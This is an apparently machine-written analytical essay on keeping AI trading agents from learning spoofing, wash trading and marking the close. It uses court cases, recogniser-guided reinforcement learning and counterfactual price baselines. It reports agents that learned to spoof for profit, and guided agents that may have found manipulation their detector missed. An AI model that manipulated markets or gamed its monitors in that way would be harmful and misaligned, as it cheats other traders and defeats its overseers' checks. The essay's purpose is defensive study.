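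A minimum resting time makes the decoy riskier, but how much riskier depends on the stock. In a sell-heavy book, a sell order at the back of the queue in Apple has a 4% chance of trading within half a second and a 44% chance within five seconds. In Cisco, the chance within five seconds is only 7%. The agent can lower the risk by posting deeper in the book, where only a large market order would reach the decoy. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) includes this choice in its model. A five-second minimum would also force honest market makers to leave their quotes in place after the price had moved against them. Exempting market makers would avoid this, but the agent that learned to spoof in this model is itself a market maker.

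## Turning enforcement cases into prohibited patterns

A court considers everything the trader did around a cancellation, while a penalty on cancellations covers only the cancellation itself. A designer can imitate the court by taking a decided case, listing the facts that mattered to the decision, and penalising or blocking any sequence of orders that shares them.

### Spoofing

Michael Coscia received a three-year prison sentence for trades that two computer programs made for him over about ten weeks in 2011. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit decision that upheld his conviction, describes one of the trades. The program offered five copper futures contracts for sale slightly above the market price, then placed large buy orders at rising prices. The apparent demand attracted a buyer for the five contracts. The program then bid for five contracts one price step lower, placed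 sell orders totalling 184 contracts, bought its five, and cancelled the sell orders. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's programs repeated it tens of thousands of times and earned $1.4 million.

One way to write this as a condition is to compare what the agent cancelled with what it traded. Suppose the agent trades $v$ contracts. Let $D$ be the total size of the orders it had on the opposite side at that moment and cancelled within the next second. The pattern is

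$$D \ge k\,v.$$

In Coscia's copper trade, $D/v$ was about 37, but it is only 2 for the decoy order of 20,000 shares and the purchase of 10,000. A threshold of 10 therefore catches Coscia's trade and misses the decoy. Lowering the threshold to 2 catches both, but it also catches a market maker that shows 200 shares on one side and 100 on the other, trades the 100, and cancels the 200 to post a new price.

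It works better to compare the cancelled order with the depth of the book, as Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, do in a simulator for testing the controls around trading agents. One of their rules flags a cancelled order if it meets all of these conditions:

- It was at least three times the typical quantity at the best bid and ask.
- It stood within three price steps of the best price on its side.
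- Less than 10% of it traded.
- The agent traded on the opposite side while it was in the book.
- The agent cancelled it within three minutes of placing it.

The decoy meets all of them because it is more than seven times the typical quantity of 2,750 shares. The market maker's 200 shares are far too few to qualify. Two further rules cover orders spread over several prices and groups of smaller orders that add up to a large total.

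A dealer who cancelled a large genuine order after bad news could still meet all five conditions. The Seventh Circuit drew the line at the trader's plan when placing the order. A lawful trader cancels because of something that happens later, whereas a spoofer never means the order to trade. Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders anyway. The court answered with evidence about his trading as a whole, including these figures:

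| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share that traded on the Chicago exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his own small orders |
| Share left open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size (all his orders) | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

The court held that no single piece of evidence had to establish spoofing, but that the evidence as a whole allowed a jury to infer intent. The programmer had also testified that Coscia wanted something to act "like a decoy". He said the programs cancelled the large orders after a few milliseconds, as soon as one of them began to trade, or once the small order had traded.

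A designer can calculate the trading statistics for an agent, but they describe thousands of orders, so a penalty based on them falls on a whole batch of sessions and gives the agent little indication of which order caused it. The statistics can also miss a less extreme spoofer. If an agent places one decoy order for 20,000 shares and buys 10,000 with another order, its average order is 150% of its average trade, well within the ordinary range. A learned policy also has no written cancellation conditions, so developers would have to infer them by testing how the agent reacts when its large order starts to trade.

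### Wash trading

Self-trades are much easier to write as a prohibited pattern. If $A$ is the set of accounts the firm controls, a trade is a self-trade when the buyer's and seller's accounts are both in $A$. Software can check this exactly, and can block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would trade against one of the firm's own resting orders.

Nandi and colleagues had two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, make markets in their simulator. Without any controls or a reminder about conduct, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions because it posted new orders that crossed its own old quotes. Blocking such orders reduced the number to zero. The full set of controls rejected 89 of Sonnet's orders, but only 16 were potential self-trades, so the self-trade block interfered little with its work. With the block in place, however, the absence of self-trades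 is no evidence of how the agent would behave without it.

The test detects self-trades exactly, but it does not establish the offence, which also depends on what the trader knew. Sonnet's self-trades look like careless quoting, whereas in the Eighth Circuit's *Wilson v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2003), Donald Wilson was liable only if he had knowingly taken part in wash sales. A check for common ownership would also have missed the eleven wheat futures transactions in that case, because other traders took the opposite side of Mitsubishi's trades. Mitsubishi began and ended each transaction with the same net position, but the transactions created an apparent profit in the contract closest to delivery. Mitsubishi actually lost $20,263, while the other traders appear to have made a guaranteed profit without the usual risk of holding a position.

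A wider condition would flag any group of trades among the same parties that leaves everyone's position unchanged. It would also flag two market makers if one happened to buy from the other and sell back a minute later. Unlike Wilson's group, they carried the risk that the price would move in between. How much risk is enough was disputed in Wilson's case. The judge who first heard it concluded that the participants believed their risk was minimised but not eliminated, and dismissed the charges. The CFTC rejected that finding, and the appeals court upheld the CFTC.

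### Marking the close

Donald Koch, an investment adviser, bought shares in small banks for his clients. After the 2008 crash, clients began to check their accounts online, and Koch wanted the shares to appear to have kept their value. In *Koch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2015), the D.C. Circuit upheld the SEC's finding that he marked the close in three of these stocks. On 31 December 2009, his firm bought 3,200 shares of High Country Bancorp in the last five minutes of trading. The stock closed at $19.50, although nobody else had paid more than $17.50 that day.

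As a condition on the agent's purchases, this might be

$$\frac{q_{\text{last 5 min}}}{q_{\text{day}}} \ge 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{close}} - P_{\text{others}} \ge \delta,$$

where $q$ is the number of shares the agent bought and $P_{\text{others}}$ is the last price at which other traders dealt before it started. High Country meets both parts for any $\delta$ up to two dollars.

Cheviot Financial, another of Koch's shares, does not meet a condition based on the closing price. His broker bought at $7.99 seven seconds before the close, but a later trade by someone else set the closing price at $7.39. Koch was still liable, because the offence requires intent to influence the price, not success in doing so. The designer can fix the condition by using the price the agent paid instead of the closing price. That catches Cheviot but helps little with the third share, Carver Bancorp, where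 Koch wanted a close of $9.05. Sellers were already asking that price, so an ordinary buyer in a hurry would have paid it too.

The SEC accepted that some of these trades, taken alone, could look like honest attempts to buy shares that rarely trade. But Koch made his intent clear in his messages, telling the broker to move one price as near to $25 as possible "without appearing manipulative". For a trading agent, the closest equivalent to that instruction is a reward that values its shares at the closing price.

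### Rules, standards and open lists

Lawyers would call all of these conditions rules. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates rules from standards by whether their content is decided before people act or afterwards, when a judge applies the standard to what they did. The London Stock Exchange's allowance of 500 quotes per trade was a rule, while the ban on misleading signals is largely a standard. Rules usually take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to apply, both for judges and for people trying to work out in advance what they may do.

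*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) repeats the point that timing is separate from complexity, so a rule can be extremely detailed. By this definition, even a recogniser, a trained classifier that scores how closely a sequence of orders resembles a forbidden pattern, acts as a rule once its training ends, although nobody could write out its content. The nearest thing to a standard would be a compliance officer who judged each session after it finished, which would be very expensive for thousands of training sessions.

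Kaplow expects people's conduct to reflect the law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires. A trading agent learns what a rule requires by trial and error, and its conduct can come to match the rule very closely, including by exploiting gaps in what the rule prohibits.

EU law combines a general ban with specific examples. Article 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014) starts with the ban, then lists conduct that counts as manipulation "inter alia" (among other things). An annex adds nine non-exhaustive indicators. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) names more than twenty practices that illustrate those indicators. In its preamble, the Commission tells authorities and traders to consider "other unspecified circumstances" as well.

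The examples include patterns that a designer would not get from single cases. One example of marking the close is placing large orders just before the closing auction and cancelling them seconds before the exchange calculates the price. A designer would not get that pattern from Koch's case, because the pattern involves no purchase. The regulation also counts changes to an order as orders, so it covers traders who move a decoy instead of cancelling it. But many of the examples still depend on the trader's purpose. Layering, for instance, involves placing orders on one side of the book "in order to execute a trade on the other side".

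A finite list of prohibited patterns causes more trouble in training than in court. Let $M$ be the set of all manipulative order sequences and $L$ the set that matches a listed pattern. Some sequences in $L$ are lawful, and penalising them costs the firm profit. The sequences in $M$ but outside $L$ are a more serious problem. A court can still punish them under the general ban, but a reward that penalises only listed patterns does not reduce the profit from them. Training also pushes the agent towards the most profitable sequence outside $L$ that it can find. Even if the list matches 99 of the last 100 prosecuted schemes, the agent may learn the hundredth if it can carry it out.

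### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that such gaps are normal. It compares a reward to a contract between someone who wants a job done and the person who does it. A complete contract would specify the payment for every action in every circumstance, and economists have long accepted that nobody can write one. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete but doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

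Several of the reasons apply to manipulation. Just as the parties to a contract cannot foresee every situation, a designer cannot list tactics that nobody has tried. Drafting is costly, and so is setting a separate threshold for every stock. Some terms are useless because no one can verify them, and an intent to cancel is hard to verify in a learned policy. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a gap to renegotiate later, as a firm might retrain its agent after a new court decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where designers must also translate complex human values into a reward.

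Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an obvious weakness in the comparison, which is that a human contractor has their own interests, while an AI system gets its goal from the designer. They reply that once training starts with a flawed reward, the system pursues that reward instead of what the designer meant, so a conflict of interest still arises.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs supply the missing terms, and people know this when they act. An agent in training gets no such signal unless the designer adds one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build systems that can fill gaps as people do. A recogniser is a modest step in that direction, since it learns from examples and may generalise to sequences no one listed.

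### Training an agent with a recogniser

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) presents what Byrd believed to be the first method for discouraging accidental spoofing during training. The simulated market had 1,000 ordinary traders and ten high-frequency traders. Half of the ordinary traders placed random orders around their own valuation of the share, and the other half traded when the price differed from their valuation. The high-frequency traders predicted prices from the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book.

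Byrd first wrote a spoofing program that bought shares, placed bids slightly below the best bid, waited for the order-book traders to push the price up, sold, and cancelled the bids. Byrd ran 1,160 simulated days with different settings and split each trader's actions into sequences of 20. This produced about 2.6 million sequences, of which 3.2% came from the spoofer. Byrd then trained a neural network to distinguish the spoofer's sequences from the rest.

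The network could use four facts about each action: whether it placed or cancelled an order, whether the order was to buy or sell, its price and its size. The first two alone were nearly enough, so the final recogniser ignored price and size. On about 522,000 sequences outside its training data, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing sequence. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the recogniser only had to separate one hand-written spoofing program from its honest version and three other kinds of trader. Byrd lists no dedicated market maker among them.

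Byrd then replaced the spoofer with Q-learning agents, which learn an estimate $Q_{sa}$ of the value of action $a$ in situation $s$. The situation included whether the agent held shares, had open orders and would reach its profit target by selling. The agent could buy immediately, post a bid below the market, refresh that bid, cancel it, sell its shares or wait. Its reward was the gain or loss when it sold, less a small cost per message. A restricted version could only buy immediately, sell or wait.

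Byrd used the recogniser's score $\Theta$, which runs from 0 to 1, in two ways. One reduced the reward $r$ for closing a profitable position:

$$r' = r\,\bigl[1 - \Theta(a_0{:}a_{19})\bigr].$$

Here $a_0{:}a_{19}$ are the agent's last 20 actions. The other, action reranking, left the reward alone and changed the probability of choosing each action:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,Q_{sa}[1-\Theta(a,\,a_0:a_{18})]}}{\sum_j e^{\,Q_{sj}[1-\Theta(j,\,a_0:a_{18})]}}.$$

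Before each choice, the program adds every possible action to the agent's recent history and scores the result.

Neither formula bans an action. The first can reduce the profit from spoofing to zero but never below it. The second can leave a suspicious action fairly likely. Suppose cancelling has a value of 3 and waiting a value of 1. The agent cancels 88% of the time if neither action looks suspicious, and still 27% of the time if cancelling gets the maximum score of 1. If an action's value is negative, a high score raises it towards zero, which makes the suspicious action more likely.

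Each learning agent trained for 10 simulated days, then traded for 10 more. Byrd repeated this ten times for each type. The table gives average daily results in dollars. The last column averages the results of the order-book traders, excluding the one with the fastest connection.

| Agent | Recogniser score | Agent's profit | Order-book trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, honest | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
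| Hand-written, spoofing | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Learning, restricted | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Learning, unconstrained | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learning, guided by reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |
| Learning, guided by reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |

The unconstrained agent learned to spoof with only profit as its goal. Its profit in the table is for bids of 2,500 shares, and with other sizes it earned between $23,644 and $120,997. Both guided agents had much lower scores and avoided the unconstrained agent's occasional very large losses. Byrd thinks those losses occurred when the agent's false bids accidentally traded.

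### What the guided agents may have learned

Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned good profits without learning to spoof. But they earned about forty times as much as the honest and restricted agents, and the typical order-book trader still lost about $85,000 a day alongside them, compared with less than $2,000 alongside an honest agent.

The ten order-book traders together lost about $768,000 a day when they traded alongside the reranking agent. The agent received less than 3% of that amount, and almost all the rest went to the 1,000 ordinary traders. The order-book traders lost about $13,000 in total with the honest program, $1.4 million with the hand-written spoofer and $7 million with the unconstrained agent. The reranking agent's score was 95% lower than the hand-written spoofer's, but the order-book traders still lost about half as much with the reranking agent as with the spoofer.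 This comparison is rough because order sizes may have differed between the runs.

One lawful explanation is that the guided agents could also post a bid and wait for a seller, which is cheaper than buying at the price immediately available, the only option the honest program and the restricted agent had. The $500 a day that the honest agents made may therefore greatly understate what honest trading could earn in this market. The order-book traders' losses don't prove deception either, because these traders predicted prices from the balance of the book, and a large genuine bid would have distorted their predictions just as a false one did.

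The guided agents may instead have found a kind of spoofing that the recogniser missed. Byrd had found that small false bids provoked less of a response than large ones, but the recogniser ignored order size, so it could not have detected the contrast between large and small orders that helped to convict Coscia. The guided agents were also trained to get low scores from this recogniser, so their low scores are weak evidence that they traded honestly. The ordinary traders also gained and the order-book traders lost, as they had under open spoofing.

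Occasional spoofing of the familiar kind probably explains only part of the profit. If profit rose in proportion to the score, the reranking agent's score of 0.043 would correspond to about $3,500 a day, not $21,871. Most of the money seems to have come from conduct that the recogniser scored as normal.

The reward formula also gave the agents less reason to be honest than one might expect. The unconstrained agent made $61,764 with an average score of 0.755, which would still count as about $15,000 under the formula, nearly thirty times the honest program's profit. The reward-guided agent's result counts as about $18,500. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying averages, but they suggest that the guided agent had to find a strategy far more profitable than the honest program's before it was worth giving up spoofing.

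Byrd's paper does not settle which explanation is right. It does not report how many of the guided agents' bids traded and how many they cancelled. If an agent that could post bids but never cancel them also earned about $20,000, the lawful explanation would become much more plausible.

### Later recognisers

Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only discourage what the recogniser detects, and recommends that firms use several recognisers together. Byrd's follow-up, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), studies manipulation through what an agent writes rather than through order patterns.

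In November 2026, Nandi and colleagues returned to orders and tested written rules and a learned detector on the same trading activity. The rules raised no false alarms in 500 sessions of lawful trading by scripted programs. But automated searches for profitable order schedules found some that triggered none of the rules.

The learned detector used seven measurements per session, including the share of displayed orders the trader cancelled and how large those orders were relative to the book. It flagged all 2,400 sessions with the schedules that had escaped the rules, but also 15 of 100 sessions by a large, lawful market maker. It flagged none of the 400 sessions by other lawful programs. The perfect detection rate has the same weakness as Byrd's, because the detector had trained on schedules of the same general type. The detector relied most on how often a trader accepted other people's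 prices instead of posting its own. All of the manipulative schedules did this and the lawful programs mostly did not, but many honest investors also trade this way.

They also tried a combination like the one Byrd recommends, adding the written rules and a limit on messages per trade to the learned detector. The learned detector had already caught every manipulative session, so the additions caught no more, and they raised false alarms for the large market maker from 15 to 23 in 100.

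## Measuring an artificial price against the price without the agent

A recogniser judges the orders an agent sends, whereas the older American offence of price manipulation also depends on what those orders did to the price. A designer can try to measure that effect by comparing the actual price with a counterfactual price, an estimate of what the price would have been if the agent had not traded, or had traded differently. For a policy $\pi$ and a session of $T$ steps, the distortion is

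$$D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl|P_t^{\pi} - P_t^{0}\bigr|\right],$$

where $P_t^{\pi}$ is the price with the agent, $P_t^{0}$ is the counterfactual price, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many sessions. The designer can subtract $\lambda D$ from the reward or cap $D$. Either way, the result depends on the choice of $P^0$.

### Three possible baselines

The agent has to buy 10,000 shares when the midpoint is 50.01. If it buys them without posting the decoy, the midpoint rises to 50.02. If it posts the decoy first, other traders lower their quotes by two cents, and the same purchase leaves the midpoint at 50.00. The table shows the distortion just after the purchase, in cents.

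| Baseline | Purchase alone | Decoy and purchase |
|---|---|---|
| No trading by the agent (50.01) | 1 | 1 |
| The same purchase without a decoy (50.02) | 0 | 2 |
| Underlying value, if that is 50.03 | 1 | 3 |
| Underlying value, if that is 50.00 | 2 | 0 |

The two strategies look equally bad when measured from the no-trade price, because the decoy pushes the price down by more than the purchase pushes it up. Comparing the agent with an honest reference strategy distinguishes them. But someone has to write the reference strategy, and if it is too restricted, the comparison will count lawful trading as distortion. Byrd's honest program, for example, could only buy at the price immediately available, so it would be a poor reference for an agent that may also post bids.

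When the baseline is the share's underlying value, the ranking depends on that value. If the share is worth 50.00, the decoy appears to have corrected the price.

### Running the same session twice

In a simulator, the designer can run each session with and without the agent, but both runs need the same random draws. Suppose the closing price varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 50 cents. Two runs with independent random draws would close about 56 cents apart on average even if the agent did nothing, and a penalty on the absolute gap would count that random difference against the agent.

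Averaging the signed differences removes this bias but can take many runs. Detecting a two-cent effect at three standard errors would take 11,250 pairs of unrelated runs. If using the same random draws in both runs of a pair gives their prices a correlation of 0.99, about 113 pairs are enough. Each simulated trader should have its own sequence of random numbers. Otherwise, one extra order from the agent can shift every later draw and make the two runs diverge for no economic reason.

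Wang and colleagues used this design to measure spoofing. In each pair of runs, the other traders followed the same strategies, arrived at the same times and received the same information about the share's value. The spoofer posted an order to buy 200 units one price step below the best bid and moved it whenever the best bid changed. The researchers let the spoofer react instantly, so the order never traded and could affect prices only through what other traders inferred from it. They ran 20,000 pairs for each setting.

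Prices rose in every setting that included traders who read the order book, and they rose more with 28 traders than with 65. In the smaller markets, the traders who read the book together lost an average of 184 units of surplus (their total gains from trade), while those who ignored it together gained 19. In the larger markets, the first group lost 238 and the second gained 40. The spoofer misled only the traders who read the book. The others kept pricing their orders as before and sometimes sold to the misled traders at higher prices.

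Spoofing had no effect in markets where every trader ignored the order book. A designer who trains an agent in such a market will therefore measure no price distortion from a spoof order, however large it is.

The same study compares a spoofing agent with an honest version of it. Both bought a unit cheaply, waited and sold it, but only the spoofer spoofed during the wait. With 28 traders, the honest version earned 201.8 on average and the spoofer earned 206.1, so most of the spoofer's profit came from trading that would have been profitable without spoofing.

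### How realistic the simulated response is

Wang and colleagues wrote their traders' rules by hand. Developers can instead train a neural network on real order data to generate the whole market's orders. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on five Nasdaq stocks by inserting series of 100 small orders that traded immediately. In "blind" runs, the inserted orders traded but were hidden from the model. The difference between the normal and blind runs is the simulated traders' reaction, separate from the mechanical effect of removing orders from the book. A decoy works almost entirely through that reaction, though the researchers did not test decoys.

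The models did react, but not quite as real markets do. Their price impact grew with order size raised to a power between 0.63 and 1.21, whereas the power in real markets is about 0.5, a square-root pattern. If a simulator matched the real market for one small order and these power laws held, it would overstate the impact of an order 100 times larger by a factor of 1.8 to 26. Real impact also falls to about half its peak after the order ends, but Nigmatulin and colleagues found no decay in any model. A distortion penalty calculated with these models would therefore keep counting impact that had already faded in the real market.

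Results from too few trading days can also look precise but be wrong, and more runs of the same days do not solve this problem. Nigmatulin and colleagues used 1,024 runs in each direction for every stock and phase of the test, spread over 20 trading days. When they used fewer than five days, the confidence interval was often narrower than the one from the full sample, yet it contained the full-sample estimate only 40% to 68% of the time.

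Simpler simulators also have errors. According to *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026), in a standard model where the rate of new orders depends on the queues in the book, the market continues "as if nothing happened" once a large order is complete. In *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025), simulated impact rose in a straight line and then stayed level. This changed only after the model's inputs included whether recent trades had been mostly purchases or sales.

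These errors do not cancel out in training, because the agent keeps the strategies that earn the most after the penalty, and those tend to be ones whose distortion the simulator underestimates.

### Estimating the missing price from real data

*Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) points out that recorded traders cannot respond to the agent, so a replay of their orders gives only the price without the agent. After live trading, the designer has only the price with the agent and must estimate the price without it. The simplest method is to estimate the impact of each of the agent's trades with a formula and subtract it from the observed price, but the result is only as accurate as the formula.

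Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes*, use a fuller model to work backwards from the orders that were placed. The model generates possible orders at random and gives each a random number. An order is placed only if its number is below the current rate for orders of that type, and for new limit orders that rate depends on the length of the queue. Suppose the agent's purchase shortened the queue of sell orders and so raised the rate of new sell limit orders from four per second to five. The number for a sell limit order placed at that moment is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5, so there is an 80% chance that it was below 4 and the order would have been placed without the agent's purchase.

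The exchange's records do not contain these numbers or the orders that traders might have placed but didn't. The program draws both at random in a way that fits the record, removes the agent's orders and reruns the session. Repeating this produces a range of possible prices without the agent. Even a perfect model cannot narrow the range to a single price, because the record lacks the necessary information.

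The method requires a record of every limit order, cancellation and trade, with the agent's own orders marked. Its assumptions also fit some forms of manipulation poorly. The model assumes that other traders' market orders respond to earlier market orders but not to the displayed queues of limit orders, so if a decoy order works by prompting others to sell immediately, the reconstruction will miss that effect.

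Experts in court can compare the suspect price with a related one. For gasoline futures, they might use data from ordinary days to estimate how gasoline prices move with heating oil prices, then use that regression to predict gasoline's price on the suspect day. An event study tests whether the unexplained price change around the suspect trades is unusually large. If the unexplained change in the last few minutes normally has a standard deviation of three cents, a four-cent push on a single day is unremarkable. Over 20 similar days, the standard error of the average falls to about 0.7 cents, so an average push of four cents would be highly unusual. A regulator can wait for 20 days of evidence, but a training penalty must be calculated for each session or batch of sessions.

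Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, considers relative prices a far better guide than absolute ones, because a manipulated price can fall for unrelated reasons and still be too high. But the comparison is accurate only if the manipulation hasn't also moved the related price. In the CFTC's case against the trading firm Optiver, heavy trading in one fuel coincided with price moves in the same direction in others. If a trader pushes gasoline up by ten cents and heating oil follows by four, a regression based on the two moving equally will show a distortion of only six cents.

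Some evidence of manipulation does not require a counterfactual price. Pirrong describes how the soybean trader Ferruzzi took delivery of soybeans through futures contracts when beans in the ordinary cash market were about 30 cents a bushel cheaper. Pirrong argues that no competitive merchant would have done so. This argument again compares the trader with an honest reference strategy, here in the choice of where to buy. The comparison is evidence that the conduct was abnormal, but it does not measure how far the price moved.

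### When moving a price makes it more accurate

Suppose a share is worth 101 dollars but trades at 100. An agent that has correctly worked out its value buys until the price reaches 100.80. The distortion $D$ from the no-trade price is 0.80, but the pricing error has fallen from 1 to 0.20. Economists call this price discovery, and a penalty on $D$ discourages it. Pirrong likewise objects to treating every price change as manipulation, writing that manipulation "distorts prices, rather than merely moves them".

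The designer could penalise only an increase in the pricing error,

$$\max\bigl(0,\;|P^{\pi} - v| - |P^{0} - v|\bigr),$$

where $v$ is the underlying value. The informed buyer then pays nothing. Spoofing would often still incur a penalty, since in the 2017 version of their study Wang and colleagues found that it significantly increased the pricing error. But the formula also exempts an agent that uses a decoy to push an underpriced share towards its value, even though it deceives other traders in the process. In the example, the agent could push the price as high as 102 before the error exceeded the original one dollar.

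Outside a simulator, nobody knows $v$. A later price is the obvious substitute, because manipulated prices should return to normal while informed trading should have a lasting effect. In the Optiver case, however, Pirrong finds that gasoline prices stayed high or low long after the firm had stopped trading. Other traders may have mistaken its orders for informed ones. If so, a test based on the later price would also wrongly classify those orders as informed.

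An honest reference strategy avoids penalising the agent for its information if the strategy has the same information. Like the agent, it would buy until the price reached 100.80, so the measured distortion would be zero. If the reference strategy has less information, the designer still penalises the agent for the information it has.

### The DRW case

The court that decided the DRW case in 2018 faced the same question. Don Wilson and the firm DRW believed certain interest-rate swap futures were priced too low and already held positions that would gain from a rise. The exchange based the daily settlement price partly on bids and offers posted between 2:45 and 3:00 p.m., including those that never traded. DRW posted bids in that window to raise the price, which increased the value of its positions and the daily payments it received on them. According to *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder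 For The CFTC To Prove* (Goelman, 2019), Wilson admitted trying to move the price, and the attempt succeeded.

Measured from the no-trade price, this was a distortion. The CFTC argued that the intent to affect the settlement price was enough to make the resulting price artificial, whether or not the bids reflected fair value, as Millar and Pantano, in *Open Market Manipulation*, describe. Judge Richard Sullivan rejected this. The judge held that pushing a price towards its "true" value is not manipulation and called the CFTC's reasoning "tautological", according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The CFTC and Market Manipulation* (2018). The CFTC had to prove that the defendants meant to create a price they knew was artificial, and the judge found an "abject failure to produce evidence" of that, as quoted in Bracewell's *Bring Out Your Dead!*

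The ruling therefore came close to using underlying value as the baseline. Goelman objects that this makes manipulation even harder to prove. Regulators have also argued that the trader's purpose can be decisive by itself. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale power markets, has said the difference between a lawful and an unlawful trade may be "nothing more than a trader's manipulative purpose". On this view, an order with a hidden purpose misleads other traders about why it was placed.

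Millar and Pantano, who defend companies in such cases, reply that an order conveys only that someone is willing to trade a certain quantity at a certain price, so nobody is deceived unless the price becomes artificial. Their argument would cover a genuine bid like those DRW said it was entitled to make, but not a decoy, because the agent does not want it to trade.

The CFTC can also avoid the problem by using its newer Rule 180.1. In a 2018 order against Lansing Trade Group, quoted by Marcus and Kneller, the agency said the rule does not even require an intent to affect prices. On this reading, an agent could break Rule 180.1 with a measured distortion of zero. A penalty based on the no-trade price would also discourage bids like DRW's, which the court found lawful under the older rule.

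## Testing intent by where the profit comes from

A developer can work out how a trading agent's strategy makes money, even though the agent leaves no messages about its aims. If the strategy profits only because the agent moved prices, and would otherwise lose money, then training has probably rewarded the agent for moving them. Several economists and lawyers define manipulation along these lines, by the source of the trader's profit rather than the trader's state of mind.

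### Splitting the profit

Suppose a share is worth 50.01 dollars and the best ask is 50.02. An agent buys 10,000 shares while the exchange is calculating the closing average. The buying pushes the price up, so the agent pays 50.07 on average, six cents above value, and loses 600 dollars. The closing average rises by three cents. The agent's reward includes contracts on 100,000 shares that settle at this average, and these contracts gain 3,000 dollars, so the net profit is 2,400 dollars.

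Compared with not trading at all, the profit is

$$\Pi = \sum_t q_t\,(v - P_t^0) \;+\; \Bigl[\psi\,(\beta - \beta^0) - \sum_t q_t\,(P_t - P_t^0)\Bigr].$$

Here $q_t$ is the number of shares bought at time $t$, $v$ is the value of each share, $P_t$ is the price paid, $\psi$ is the number of linked contracts and $\beta$ is the benchmark. A superscript 0 marks prices the agent has not moved, which the designer has to estimate. The first sum is the profit at those prices, here a loss of 100 dollars because the agent buys at the ask. The bracket is the profit from moving prices, which is 3,000 dollars on the contracts less 500 dollars in higher purchase costs.

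### Four definitions as conditions on a strategy

In 1991, Daniel Fischel and David Ross defined a manipulator as someone who trades to move a price in a certain direction, does not believe the price would move that way otherwise, and profits solely from moving it. A learned strategy meets the last condition if its total profit is positive but its profit from sources other than moving the price is zero or negative.

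Fischel and Ross gave this definition to argue that the law should abandon the concept. They thought nobody could reliably observe a trader's purpose. According to *Is Stock Manipulation Bad?*, they also argued that the trades are real, so prosecutors cannot point to any bad conduct. The first objection is weaker for a developer, who can rerun an agent's strategy thousands of times under different conditions.

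Kyle and Viswanathan (2008), in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, would call a strategy illegal manipulation only if the trader intends a scheme that makes prices less accurate and markets less liquid. A developer could check for both effects in simulation by comparing the average pricing error and the cost of trading with and without the agent.

Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) object in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* that a test requiring harm to both price accuracy and liquidity would miss a strategy that seriously damages one and slightly improves the other. The agent buying at the close may be an example. It makes the price less accurate, but by their analysis dealers do not lose money on average to this kind of trader, so they have no reason to widen their spreads. The losses fall on the people on the other side of the contracts.

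Ledgerwood, Taylor and colleagues (2011), in *Losing Money to Increase Profits*, offer a third definition of manipulation, which is intentionally losing money on trades that set a price in order to benefit positions tied to that price. Ledgerwood and Carpenter, in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, call the losing trades the trigger, the price the nexus and the positions that gain the target. In their example, someone sells a 500,000-dollar condominium for 100,000, which lowers an index of 20 recent sales from 500,000 to 480,000, and then buys 50 condominiums at the index price. The seller loses 400,000 dollars on the sale and saves a million on the purchases, and would break even with 20 purchases.

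Let $S(\pi)$ be the expected profit of strategy $\pi$ on the price-setting trades alone. The condition is then

$$L(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} S(\pi') - S(\pi) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \psi\,(\beta - \beta^0) > L(\pi).$$

The loss $L$ is measured against the trader's best alternative, because Ledgerwood and Carpenter also count profitable trades that earn less than the trader could have made. The agent's best alternative at the close was not to trade, so $L$ is 600 dollars and the gain is five times the loss. Financier Worldwide's *How to think about market manipulation* notes that a gain-to-loss ratio of one or less rules out manipulation, since the trader gains nothing overall. On the figures in their cases, the ratio was at least 7 for Phillips and about 12 for Jane Street on 17 January 2024. A high ratio alone does not prove manipulation.

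Fox and colleagues divide manipulation into three categories, including misstatement manipulation, which uses a false statement, and "naked" open-market manipulation, a round trip that profits because buying moves the price more than selling does. In their example of the latter, a trader buys 10,000 shares at an average of 10.55 while the bid rises from 10.00 to 11.00, then sells them at an average of 10.75 and makes 2,000 dollars. At the original bid of 10.00 and ask of 10.10, the same trades would have lost 1,000 dollars, so moving the price contributed 3,000 dollars.

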